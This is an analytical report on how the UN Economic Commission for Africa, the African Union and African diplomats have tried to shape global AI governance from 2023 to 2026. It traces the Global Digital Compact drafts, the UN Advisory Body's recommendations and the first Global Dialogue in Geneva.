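# The UN Economic Commission for Africa and the African voice in global AI governance

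## What ECA is and who can speak for Africa at the United Nations

The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (ECA, also written UNECA) is the UN's regional body for economic and social development in Africa. It has 54 member states and is based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Since 2023 ECA has tried to win African countries more say in the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the rules, standards and institutions that steer how companies and states build and use the technology. It does this mostly by holding meetings, writing studies and helping governments draft common texts before UN negotiations.

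ECA is not a party to those negotiations and cannot adopt a position on Africa's behalf. The African Union (AU), a separate organisation of 55 African states, can do so. Its secretariat, the African Union Commission (AUC), prepares the text, and the Union's political organs adopt it. At UN headquarters in New York, African ambassadors negotiate with other countries as the African Group. ECA is part of the UN, while the AUC is part of the AU, though both are called commissions and are based in Addis Ababa. The AU has one member that ECA does not, the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara and is not a UN member.

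### ECA's mandate and its limits

The UN's Economic and Social Council set up ECA in 1958 as one of five regional commissions. ECA's *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure*, the legal basis for its work, allows it to study Africa's economic and technological problems and publish its findings. It may also advise governments that want advice, help them coordinate their policies, and send recommendations directly to them. It must first take to the Council any proposal that would have important effects on the world economy as a whole, and it may not take any action with respect to a country without that government's agreement. The terms do not give ECA the power to negotiate for member states or to bind them.

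South Africa's history in ECA shows the difference between recommending and deciding. In the 1960s the Council barred South Africa from the Commission's work until it changed its racial policy. The Commission recommended readmitting South Africa in May 1994, and the Council decided to do so in July.

Strictly speaking, the Commission is the 54 governments meeting in session. The staff in Addis Ababa are its secretariat, which is part of the UN Secretariat. The UN pays for the secretariat's administrative budget, and the UN Secretary-General, not the African member states, appoints its head, the executive secretary. Claver Gatete, a Rwandan economist and former finance minister, was Rwanda's ambassador to the UN when the UN announced his appointment on 6 October 2023. He took up the post late that year and still held it in October 2026.

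Governments influence ECA mainly through the yearly Conference of African Ministers of Finance, Planning and Economic Development, which central bank governors also attend. In 2026 the committee of experts that prepares the conference opened its meeting in Tangier, Morocco, on 28 March, ahead of the Commission's fifty-eighth session. ECA (2026) expected concrete decisions on how African countries could use innovation, data and frontier technologies. Mama Keita, one of Gatete's two deputies, argued there that Africa's growth will depend less on accumulating resources and more on innovation, data and technology (Keita, 2026, *CoM 2026, Committee of Experts*). The conference gives ECA's technology work some backing from governments, but the ministers who attend run budgets and development plans. The ambassadors who negotiate on AI in New York take their instructions mostly from foreign ministries.

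ECA groups its work into convening, research and practical help to individual countries. One of its five strategic directions is "advocating Africa's position at the global level", which is the closest it has to a mandate for its work on AI. ECA can advocate that position only if someone has settled what it is.

### The African Union Commission and the African Group

The African Union's founding treaty, the *Constitutive Act*, provides the basis for settling a common African position. It lists among the Union's objectives to "promote and defend African common positions" on issues of interest to the continent. The AUC's statutes give it the job of drafting these positions and coordinating member states in international negotiations. The Union's political organs then decide on the positions, chiefly the Assembly of heads of state and government, which is the supreme organ, and the Executive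 Council of ministers. Gatete is not a member of either body, and he addressed the Executive Council in Addis Ababa on 28 July 2026 as a UN under-secretary-general (Gatete, 2026, *Statement by Mr. Claver Gatete at the 49th Ordinary Session*).

The AUC's authority is also limited. *African Union's Quest for 'One Voice'*, an essay on the law blog Afronomicslaw, stresses that the states gave this drafting and coordinating job to a secretariat with no supranational mandate. The AUC can prepare a common position and remind governments of it, but it cannot make an ambassador follow it.

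The AU doesn't normally speak for Africa at the UN either, where it has only observer status. The African Group usually speaks in the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*. The African Union Observer Mission, the AU's office in New York, describes the Group as the 54 AU members that are also UN members. They meet regularly to hear briefings, discuss draft resolutions and look for a common position. The Observer Mission helps to coordinate, and the chair passes to a different country's ambassador every month. In September 2025, for example, Guinea's ambassador chaired the Group's weekly meeting at the AU mission, according to *H.E Amb. Mohamed Edrees, Addresses African Group Meeting* (African Union, 2025).

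African diplomats take the Group seriously. When Liberia took over the chair, its ambassador said that "even the seat we occupy in the Security Council belongs to Africa", according to the Permanent Mission of Liberia's *News and Events* page. But the chair changes monthly, which is awkward for long negotiations. The Group will have about twelve chairs during a year of talks, so continuity has to come from the AU mission and from the diplomats who follow the subject for their own countries.

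Member states also speak for themselves. In June 2026 Morocco's ambassador to the UN, Omar Hilale, called for an inclusive global framework for AI governance, according to *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* (Whitehead, 2026) on the news site iAfrica. Hilale spoke about Africa's stake in AI, but he was expressing Morocco's view.

An ECA report, an African Union strategy and a negotiating position carry very different weight, even when all three deal with computing power, which AI systems need in large amounts. ECA could publish a report recommending that richer countries help African ones pay for it, but this would be advice that any government could ignore. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists high-performance computing and data centres among the things Africa has to build. The AU's Executive Council adopted that text,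 so the aim is AU policy. A negotiating position is much narrower. It might be one sentence about a fund for computing power that the African Group wants in a UN draft, and the Group may weaken the sentence, or drop it on the last night of talks in return for something its members want more.

If a phrase from an ECA paper later appears in a UN agreement, ECA may have put it there, but so may the AUC, an African delegation, or a government on another continent with the same idea. Similar wording is a reason to look for events linking the two texts, but it isn't enough to show that ECA influenced the agreement.

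### The AI unit and the Continental AI Strategy

ECA's Technology, Innovation, Connectivity and Infrastructure Division handles its work on AI. ECA's *Leadership* page lists Robert Tama Lisinge, an engineer from Cameroon, as the division's director. Mactar Seck has been chief of the division's section for emerging and frontier technologies, innovation and digital transformation, and the main official behind ECA's AI work.

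Seck's current status is not quite clear. In May 2026 ECA held a farewell lecture to mark the end of his more than two decades of service, at which he discussed seven risks to Africa's technological future and the gap between policy ambition and delivery. But an ECA press release on 3 November 2026 still listed him as chief when he moderated a session on African AI start-ups at the Africa Internet Governance Forum in Accra.

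Much of the division's work is with single countries and has little to do with UN diplomacy. In October 2026 it was helping Chad develop a national AI strategy, one of the recent projects listed on ECA's *Technology, Innovation, Connectivity and Infrastructure* page. ECA also supported an AI research centre in Brazzaville, in the Republic of Congo, which opened in February 2022. In 2024 it signed an agreement with Google that covers, among other things, research on AI policy for African policymakers and regulators. ECA calls the agreement a landmark on *Africa Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, its website for these projects. The agreement also means that Google helps to inform officials who may regulate it, which matters when reading the policy research it produces.

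The same website presents the Continental AI Strategy as a collaboration with the AUC. The AU's Executive Council adopted the strategy at its session in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024. In the acknowledgements, the AU names more than forty people from AU departments, regional economic communities, the African Development Bank and elsewhere, and lists Seck and his colleague Dereje Ashenafi among those who made substantive contributions. Amani Abou-Zeid, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, oversaw the drafting. The AUC separately thanks only one organisation for technical support, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. ECA therefore contributed through named officials, but the acknowledgements do not show that it wrote the strategy or led the work, or which passages came from Seck or Ashenafi.

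The strategy has five focus areas: using AI's benefits for development, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment, and cooperating within Africa and beyond. The fifteen areas of action under these range from datasets, skills and start-ups to ethical principles and technical safety standards. The AU asks its member states to write national AI strategies and set up ways of governing AI. It asks the AUC for a five-year implementation plan, a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on what AI means for peace and security on the continent.

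Most of the AU strategy concerns what Africans should do at home. Accelerating African participation in global AI governance is the fourteenth area of action and takes up roughly one page out of more than sixty. The strategy therefore puts the AU's authority behind the general aim of a stronger African voice, which is useful to ECA and African diplomats, but it is not a negotiating brief. It also came only two months before world leaders adopted the main UN agreement on the subject, so it had little time to affect that text.

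### The UN processes, 2023 to 2026

That agreement was one product of the Summit of the Future, held in New York in September 2024. Heads of state and government there adopted the Pact for the Future, which lists 56 actions on sustainable development, peace, science, youth and global governance. In *Pact for the Future must produce measurable results for Africans*, ECA (2026) reminded African governments that the pact will be reviewed in 2028.

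The Global Digital Compact (GDC) is the part of the Pact in which member states agreed on digital cooperation and AI. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, so no court can enforce it. ECA began collecting African views for the compact in July 2023, when it met representatives of 32 member states in Cape Town. The meeting led to a declaration.

While states were preparing the Compact, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for expert advice. His High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) began a twelve-month term on 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, whom the UN chose from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Members served in a personal capacity, so the Africans among them did not represent their governments or the continent. The Advisory Body's final report,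 *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024.

Two permanent arrangements followed. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 experts the General Assembly appointed in 2026. Their job is to summarize for governments the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without recommending policies.

General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all UN member states. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. ECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* describes a consultation that ECA held with the UN's commission for Western Asia to prepare African messages for Geneva.

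| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Consultation in Cape Town on the GDC | ECA, with 32 member states |
| October 2023 | Announcement of Gatete's appointment; start of the Advisory Body | UN Secretary-General |
| July 2024 | Adoption of the Continental AI Strategy in Accra | AU Executive Council |
| September 2024 | Publication of *Governing AI for Humanity* | Advisory Body |
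| September 2024 | Adoption of the Pact for the Future and the GDC | UN member states |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly |
| 2026 | Appointment of the Scientific Panel's 40 members | UN General Assembly |
| 2026, before July | Regional dialogue on AI governance and Addis Ababa Declaration | ECA and participants |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, in Geneva | UN member states |

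## Drafting an African position for the Global Digital Compact

ECA began its work on the GDC with a meeting in Cape Town on 4 and 5 July 2023, more than a year before the Summit of the Future. Rwanda and Sweden were then co-facilitators of the UN talks, so their ambassadors would write the drafts and look for wording every government could accept. The UN was also inviting views from individuals and organisations around the world. ECA wanted to supply an African contribution, and in 2024 it held three more consultations to compare the UN's drafts with African priorities.

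### The Cape Town meeting

The South African government helped to organise the meeting, as did the UN Development Programme, the UN's coordinator in South Africa and the office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy. ECA later counted over 70 participants from governments, companies, civil society and universities in 32 member states (*ECA and Research ICT Africa (RIA) hosted Regional Open Consultation*, 2024).

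The published list of participants is shorter, with 60 names from 26 African countries and the UN envoy's office. South Africa accounts for 23 of them. The list omits Léon Juste Ibombo, the digital economy minister of the Republic of Congo, who spoke at the meeting, but it gives a fair idea of who did the work. The largest group was advisers, engineers and directors from ministries and agencies for communications and technology. There were also four members of parliament, six ECA consultants and several people from South African internet bodies and companies. Nobody on the list came from a foreign ministry or the AUC. If the list is right about this, the meeting lacked both the officials who instruct Africa's negotiators and the secretariat that drafts common African positions.

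The speakers worried about who controls the technology. Antonio Pedro, then ECA's acting head, complained that players outside Africa get most of the benefits of AI, according to ECA's *Stakeholders provide inputs to the UN Global Digital Compact* (2023). Ibombo wanted developers to train AI models on more languages than English and Chinese. Fayaz King, from the technology envoy's office, argued that Africa should do more than supply data to a few entities. The UN's coordinator in South Africa, Nelson Muffuh, urged Africans to negotiate "from a position of strength, rather than disadvantage".

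The participants worked through eight themes: infrastructure, digital public infrastructure such as identity systems, the risks and opportunities of emerging technology, its regulation, data protection and human rights, internet fragmentation, skills, and digital public goods. ECA published the results that October as the *Draft policy declaration on the African contribution to the global digital compact* (2023). "Declaration" is a strong word for the text, which ECA describes as a report and an outcome document of the meeting, and which contains no record of a vote or of any government adopting it.

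### What the declaration asked for on AI

Two of the ten chapters deal with AI and other emerging technologies, and most of their advice is about how to regulate. The participants favoured adaptive regulation, in which a regulator starts with codes of conduct and other soft rules, observes their effects and revises them. They thought this would give much quicker feedback than statutes or treaties. They also wanted rules to depend on a product's risks, and to prescribe results while leaving companies to decide how to achieve them.

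Regulatory sandboxes get the most detailed treatment. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company test a new service without following the usual regulations. The participants expected sandboxes to help regulators learn how the technology works and to lower companies' costs during testing.

Other recommendations were about protecting people. Governments should write rules on transparency and liability for AI, and on redress for people affected by its decisions. They should also review generative AI systems to prevent malicious use, and limit the types of content these systems may produce. The participants called the safety and security problems of complex AI systems a critical threat to trust, but did not propose specific tests or standards for them.

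Much of this depends on regulators who understand AI well enough to supervise an experiment or judge a risk. The participants asked governments to work with universities and international organisations to build this expertise in the public sector. They did not estimate what this would cost or say who would pay for it.

The second AI chapter mostly repeats the first. Its recommendations are a single sentence that refers the reader to subparagraphs (a) to (c) of paragraph 20, which has no subparagraphs. ECA probably meant paragraph 19. The mistake is small, but it suggests that nobody had prepared the text for negotiation.

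The participants did not ask for African seats on a global AI body anywhere in the 57 paragraphs. In other chapters, they asked for more African representation in setting technical standards for the internet, more African participation in internet governance, and a larger African role in global governance negotiations, including those on taxing digital platforms. No UN body on AI existed in July 2023, as the Advisory Body only began work that October. Even so, the AI chapters are written mainly for national regulators. An African diplomat could have used them to explain good regulation, but would have found little in them on what the UN should set up or who should sit on it.

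### Consultations on the UN drafts

The co-facilitators published the zero draft, the first full text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), on 1 April 2024. Zambia had by then replaced Rwanda as co-facilitator. Governments held a first reading of the draft in New York on 2 and 3 May, according to the IISD (2024), a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

ECA held an online consultation on the draft on 7 May with Research ICT Africa, an African think tank on digital policy. It drew more than 100 registrations. ECA published nine recommendations, which had no formal status. Participants wanted better funding for affordable internet access, training for women and girls, and a stronger role for the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly open meeting on internet policy. They also wanted a way to involve governments that were taking little part in the talks. None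 of the nine recommendations mentions AI by name, although an ECA official discussed how the Advisory Body's work might fit into the compact.

The next day, ECA and two institutes of the United Nations University ran a workshop in Addis Ababa with over 40 African experts on data and internet governance. Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, the co-facilitators drafting the compact, chaired it. ECA's Mactar Seck presented the results of the previous day's consultation.

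Most of the discussion was about data. The experts asked for money and technical help to build skills, a study of what data rules cost small African companies, and a compact that would fit the African free trade area and the AU's data policy. In *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Data Deep Dive concluded* (2024), ECA calls these requests "key messages", and it expected the co-facilitators to present the workshop's outcome. The requests were expert advice, which the co-facilitators could use or leave out.

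A week later, on 15 May, the co-facilitators issued a first revision. ECA and the Africa Information and Communication Technologies Alliance, an industry group, scheduled a session on it with African companies for 6 June, the day governments in New York were due to start a section-by-section review. The companies wanted governments to concentrate on national implementation, calculate the returns on digital infrastructure and use existing forums. ECA did not report these recommendations until 29 July, in *Africa's Private Sector Review of the Global Digital Compact* (2024). The co-facilitators had already replaced the draft the companies discussed with a second revision on 26 June.

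### The African Union's parallel text

Meanwhile, the AUC was writing its own text. In November 2023, a month after ECA printed its declaration, African communications ministers meeting in Addis Ababa asked the AUC to prepare an African Digital Compact for the Summit of the Future. Moses Bayingana of the AUC presented a draft at ECA's consultation on 7 May. The ministers adopted the text in June, when the African Union described it and the Continental AI Strategy as Africa's contribution to the GDC and the Summit. The AU's Executive Council approved both in Accra on 18 July, according to CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024).

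The African Union's *African Digital Compact* (2024) has ten pillars. The eighth, on AI, covers many of the same topics as ECA's declaration, including risk-based regulation, skills and transparency. The AU also wanted national and regional oversight bodies, and African datasets for training models. On international questions, it went further than the Cape Town participants. It told member states to take an active part in discussions on global AI governance, and in the tenth pillar it called for "fair and significant representation" of African nations in international forums on digital governance. It did not ask for a number of seats on a particular body, but a diplomat could use this wording to support such a demand. An appendix gives African countries guidance for the GDC negotiations.

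In the acknowledgements, the AU names its own staff, members of its cyber security expert group and GIZ, the German development agency, but not ECA. The AU does not credit ECA with any of the text, though ECA gave the AUC a place to present its draft, and the AUC may have picked up ideas there or from the Cape Town declaration.

Africa therefore had two documents, each presented as the African contribution to the same negotiation. They agree on most things, which limited the harm, but differ in emphasis on control over data. The Cape Town participants listed data localisation (rules that keep data inside a country) among the causes of internet fragmentation, while the AU wanted to uphold "data sovereignty". A negotiator who had to choose had good reason to prefer the AU's text, because African governments had approved it. People at the May consultation recommended aligning the GDC with the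 AUC's work, and Seck spoke of bringing everyone towards "one framework focused on Africa". Both remarks suggest that ECA and its partners knew having two texts was a problem.

Timing was probably the larger problem. The Executive Council approved the African Digital Compact three weeks after the second revision of the GDC came out. African delegations could have used earlier versions of the African compact in New York, and ministers had backed it in June. But for most of the negotiation, the delegations had no African text on the GDC with the AU's full authority.

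### ECA and the AU at the Summit of the Future

The AU discussed a common position on the whole Pact for the Future but seems never to have adopted one, as there is no public record of its political organs doing so. Amani Africa, a research organisation that follows the AU, suggested in 2024 that the AU could draw on its existing policies to draft the position. Parfait Onanga-Anyanga, the UN's envoy to the AU, told a brainstorming session that year that it should aim to set out the continent's position for the Summit, according to UNOAU, the UN office he headed. At the Summit, the AU welcomed the Pact and endorsed its five areas. The African Digital Compact is therefore the closest thing to a common African position on the Pact, though it covers only the digital part.

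ECA supported the African position on the Global Digital Compact (GDC) with consultations and a draft declaration, but it didn't use its most prominent appearance at the Summit to promote them. In *Statement by Mr. Claver Gatete at the Interactive Dialogue 1*, delivered on 22 September, Gatete (2024) spoke about debt, tax and finance. He said that interest payments take up more than 10% of government revenue in over 20 African countries, and called for more African influence over the international financial institutions, fairer taxation of multinationals and cheaper borrowing. He mentioned neither AI nor the GDC, so the speech can't count as advocacy on AI. The omission is weak evidence about ECA's priorities, though, since the session was on global governance and development goals, and debt also limits what African governments can spend on computing.

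African states had more direct influence than ECA. In *Repositioning Africa for a multipolar global order*, Amani Africa credits Zambia, which co-facilitated the GDC, and Uganda, which led the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. When Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, the Republic of Congo moved, on behalf of the African states, that the General Assembly not vote on it. The motion carried, and the Assembly adopted the Pact and the GDC without a vote, according to the UN's record of *The Pact for the Future* (2024).

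### One demand: money for infrastructure

The Cape Town participants wanted more funding for digital infrastructure and cheaper internet access. Both demands can be traced through the UN's drafts to the adopted *Global Digital Compact*. The first revision of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024) has nearly the same wording on funding as the final text, but makes a much firmer promise on the price of internet access.

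| Text | Money | Price of internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Town declaration, 2023 | A "global infrastructure innovation fund"; "innovative financing mechanisms" | One gigabyte of mobile data for 2% or less of average monthly income |
| Zero draft, April 2024 | "innovative financing mechanisms and incentives" | Basic broadband for less than 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% |
| First revision, May 2024 | "innovative and blended financing mechanisms" | Same target as the zero draft |
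| Adopted GDC, September 2024 | "innovative and blended financing mechanisms" | Costs "accessible to the widest section of the population" |

In the zero draft, the first version of the text, the co-facilitators proposed working with development banks and companies to connect the 2.6 billion people still offline, but they didn't propose a new infrastructure fund. In May they added the word "blended", which refers to using public or charitable money to attract private investors. This may bring in more money, but it doesn't commit any government to pay.

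The zero draft kept the price target and made it stricter than the Cape Town text had, by measuring the cost against the incomes of poorer people. The target was dropped before adoption. Anyone can check whether a price meets a target of 2% of income, but almost any price could count as accessible to the widest section of the population. The zero draft also aimed for 80% of women and men to have basic digital skills, while the adopted text aims for "as many as possible".

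In the second revision of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the co-facilitators wrote near the beginning that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation", which in UN language means money, technology and training. The opening of the adopted text omits that sentence, but governments agreed to a separate principle on partnerships to provide developing countries with the "required means of implementation", without the three adjectives.

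The phrase "innovative financing mechanisms" appears in both the Cape Town declaration and the zero draft, but it is so common in development policy that the match is weak evidence of ECA's influence. The 2% target may have reached both texts from the same source. The Cape Town participants credited it to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and the co-facilitators could have taken it directly from that agency. The zero draft may also have influenced what African participants requested. When participants in the May consultation asked for an "innovative funding mechanism", they were commenting on a draft that already contained nearly the same words.

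The changes made just after the Addis Ababa workshop are more promising evidence, because Eneström and Milambo had attended it. They include "blended" and a new reference to increased investment in developing countries. But governments had commented on the draft in New York the week before, and the co-facilitators wrote in a United Nations letter of 15 May 2024 that the revision drew on input from member states and observers, and ECA is neither. Showing that ECA influenced the text would require something like an African delegation's written proposal that used ECA's wording, or a statement from one of the co-facilitators about where a phrase came from.

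The first revision also added a reference to preventing "brain drain", which matches the African Digital Compact better than anything ECA published. The AU is an observer at the UN and had a draft ready by early May, so it could have proposed the addition. But many other developing countries also lose skilled workers, and any of them could have proposed it.

### Was the GDC a gain for Africa?

In Research ICT Africa's *Harnessing global cooperation*, the organisation's head, Alison Gillwald, said the final GDC showed "a significant erosion of principles of equity, redress", and of commitments to international solidarity funding "beyond AI". She had spoken in Cape Town and her organisation had helped to run the May consultation, so she knew what Africans had asked for, but also had a stake in the result. The loss of the price and skills targets supports her view on funding and equity. Digital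 Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* describes a similar softening on data governance, where governments got more time before they had to start talks and the aim changed from an international "framework" to "arrangements".

Her words "beyond AI" exclude AI funding from the criticism. The zero draft dealt with AI separately. In it, the co-facilitators proposed a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies, which would launch in 2025 with $100 million, all from voluntary contributions.

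Gillwald also called it "perhaps a triumph" that governments had agreed on anything, given the geopolitical tensions at the time. According to Amani Africa's account of the wider Pact, the United States and its allies resisted concessions on finance, arguing that the UN was the wrong place to negotiate them. Firm promises of money would therefore have been hard to get however well African countries had prepared.

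Some of the adopted text is better for Africa than the zero draft. Governments accepted that a fair digital economy means acting against "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", a point missing from the zero draft's principles. They also recognised the need for more international financing for digital skills in developing countries, and promised to promote equitable access to satellite orbits, which matters for reaching remote areas. African governments can quote these commitments in later negotiations, although none specifies an amount of funding.

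The GDC also led to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which may matter more for AI than the wording on finance. They gave African governments and experts specific places to seek a larger role, something the Cape Town participants had not asked for.

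## From the UN advisory body on AI to the Global Dialogue

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue were among the seven recommendations in the Advisory Body's final report. African experts contributed to that report, but there is little sign that ECA did. ECA's main effort was a regional meeting in 2026 to prepare African messages for the first Global Dialogue.

### African input to the Advisory Body

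Five of the Advisory Body's 39 members came from African countries: Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia; Mohamed Farahat, a lawyer from Egypt; Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a computer scientist from Senegal; Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher from South Africa; and Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy. One of the two co-chairs, the Google executive James Manyika, grew up in Zimbabwe. None of them answered to ECA or the African Group. The report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse all of it, so the text doesn't show which ideas came from the African members.

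In the first half of 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI discussed its interim report at meetings around the world. An annex to its *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) lists 47 of these meetings, marking two as African and fifteen as European. The European ones include a dialogue between the African Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Latin American and Caribbean group at the UN had its own session in May. The annex lists none for the African Group, though its members could attend three briefings for all member states.

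The annex lists the African Observatory on Responsible AI for the African meeting on 25 March. This seems to be the consultation that the Global Center on AI Governance, a related research organisation, describes hosting in *GCG experts engaged in key AI policy processes* (2024). The centre's head, Rachel Adams, joined the Advisory Body's network of experts and was a lead consultant on the AU's Continental AI Strategy, then in draft. She is therefore a better-documented link between African policy and the Advisory Body than anyone at ECA. The think tank Research ICT Africa also sent the Advisory Body written comments. In *RIA provides feedback on the UN's interim report on AI governance* (2024), it supported the Advisory Body's concerns about inequality and concentrated power.

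The annex does not mention ECA, and the only documented link is the ECA official's talk at the consultation of 7 May. ECA may also have been involved in the other African meeting, "Shaping Global Norms", on 28 March, for which the annex gives no organiser. It could have commented through the UN's High-level Committee on Programmes, where UN bodies coordinate their work and which the Advisory Body consulted on 11 March. Or it could have been one of the more than 150 organisations that made written submissions.

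The Advisory Body also heard from individual Africans through a survey. In May 2024 the UN technology envoy's office asked experts how worried they were that harms from AI would become much more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The 348 respondents averaged 3.98 on a five-point scale. African respondents were the most worried, at 4.26.

### The recommendations and what became of them

Four of the seven recommendations matter most for what ECA and African governments want: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a network for building skills, and a fund. The other three were an exchange for comparing technical standards, a framework for governing AI training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The Advisory Body decided not to propose an international agency with powers of inspection and enforcement. It concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments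 had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

The advisory body wanted the scientific panel to publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The General Assembly set up both the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, in a resolution described in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

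The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Nine members were on stage, including one from Egypt and one from Nigeria, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the meeting's first day. Africans hold at least two of the 40 seats, and probably more. But African members can only use existing research. Song Haitao, a Chinese member, told governments that the panel lacked evidence from the Global South because AI capabilities are so concentrated elsewhere. Developing countries still found the report useful. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, said it confirmed their concerns about who controls computing power, data and expertise.

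The Advisory Body proposed a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year, with one meeting more about opportunities and the other more about risks. Governments could use the meetings to share good practice and voluntarily report serious AI incidents. The General Assembly instead chose to hold the Global Dialogue once a year for up to two days, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). Its agenda ranges from safety and human rights to open-source AI, but it cannot make binding decisions.

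The capacity network was supposed to link UN-affiliated centres that would train officials and give researchers access to expertise, computing power and data. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network of this kind. African governments have been prominent in the network. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, Kenya and Saudi Arabia started the initiative, and Senegal's minister spoke for the network in Geneva, naming Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda among the countries with centres. The network will have to avoid duplicating existing programmes. UN officials reported the same day that UN bodies had 623 AI capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body.

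The fund has made the least progress of the four. The Advisory Body wanted governments and companies to contribute money, computing time, models and data, which the fund would pass on to countries that could not get them otherwise. The body thought it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries struggle to acquire, so it aimed to "put a floor under the AI divide". The first draft of the GDC had foreseen a fund by 2025, but in July 2026 it was still a proposal. Guterres said he would shortly send the General Assembly his recommendations. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison.

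### The regional dialogue in Addis Ababa

ECA held its Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa with ESCWA, the UN's commission for Western Asia, which also has North African members. The meeting was part of the Eighth African Regional Science, Technology and Innovation Forum. It probably took place in late April 2026, because ECA usually holds that forum alongside its regional forum on sustainable development, which met in Addis Ababa from 28 to 30 April.

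ECA got the relevant UN officials to take part. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spoke online at the opening. One of the panellists was an adviser from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which helps to run the Dialogue. Saidou Madougou, director for education, science, technology and innovation at the AUC, which was absent from the participant list in Cape Town, spoke at the closing.

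African governments were less visible. Of the twelve panellists, only Amr Farouk Safwat of Egypt's communications ministry worked for one. The others included an adviser from the German development agency, an official of the West African Development Bank, and people who run companies or charities in Tunisia, South Africa and Ethiopia. Officials from Sierra Leone, South Africa and the Central African Republic had speaking slots outside the panel. All four government speakers came from ministries for science, education or communications. As in Cape Town, nobody on ECA's programme came from an African foreign ministry, and the only ambassadors to the UN were the two co-chairs.

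The meeting's main result was the Addis Ababa Declaration on AI governance, which a South African science official was to present. ECA's summary of the event lists the meeting's aims but not the declaration's demands. Participants were to discuss protecting human rights and "digital sovereignty", closing gaps in skills and capacity through existing UN programmes, promoting open-source software and open AI models, and making different regions' rules compatible. They were also to agree on "concrete policy messages" for Geneva.

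Most of these topics were already on the Global Dialogue's agenda, which the General Assembly had set the previous August. Digital sovereignty is the main addition. ECA was mostly collecting African views on topics that governments had already agreed in New York. This made the results easier to use in Geneva, but it makes any influence harder to trace.

The declaration carries little formal weight. ECA describes the participants as a mix of policymakers, international organisations, companies, academics, civil society and young people, and there is no sign that the AU's political organs adopted the text. Diplomats could also easily confuse it with UNECA's *Addis Ababa Declaration on Turning the Tide* (2026), a document on sustainable development that ECA's other forum considered that spring. That document opens with "We, African ministers and senior officials".

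### African governments in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. Delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Many African speakers asked for help with skills, infrastructure or money, and several made more specific requests.

| Country | What its representative asked for |
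|---|---|
| Algeria | A global agreement, with ways to measure progress |
| Chad | International cooperation that takes account of each country's means |
| Eswatini | Enforceable rules, with audits and remedies |
| Kenya | Affordable computing power, representative data, fair financing and a part in setting standards |
| Lesotho | A framework for organising scattered public data so that AI systems can use it |
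| Zimbabwe | A global fund for AI capacity, and mutual recognition of AI ethics standards |

The African speakers relied on different texts. Mohamed Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, said he was presenting a unified African position and listed principles that he attributed to NEPAD, the AU's development programme. Lesotho, which chairs the AU's committee of communications ministers, supported statements by the African Group and the Group of 77. Rwanda's minister, Paula Ingabire, cited a declaration on AI from a 2025 summit in Kigali.

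Speakers from fourteen African countries, including all of these, did not mention ECA's Addis Ababa Declaration. This is only weak evidence that it had no effect, since ministers rarely name the papers behind their speeches, and the African Group may have used it to prepare its own statement. One speaker, Congo's foreign minister, does seem to have acknowledged ECA itself. He thanked the partners behind his country's AI research centre, including one listed in the United Nations transcript as the "economic support community from the United Nations", which is probably a garbled translation of ECA's name. But he was thanking it for practical help with the centre rather than for its work on global governance.

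The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of López and Tammsaar's summary, lists four areas of agreement that they found. The first is that AI can help development if countries build their own capacity as well as getting access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits. The third is that human rights need protection, especially those of children, and the fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone. The first two are close to what African speakers wanted, but the abstract does not mention a global fund or digital sovereignty.

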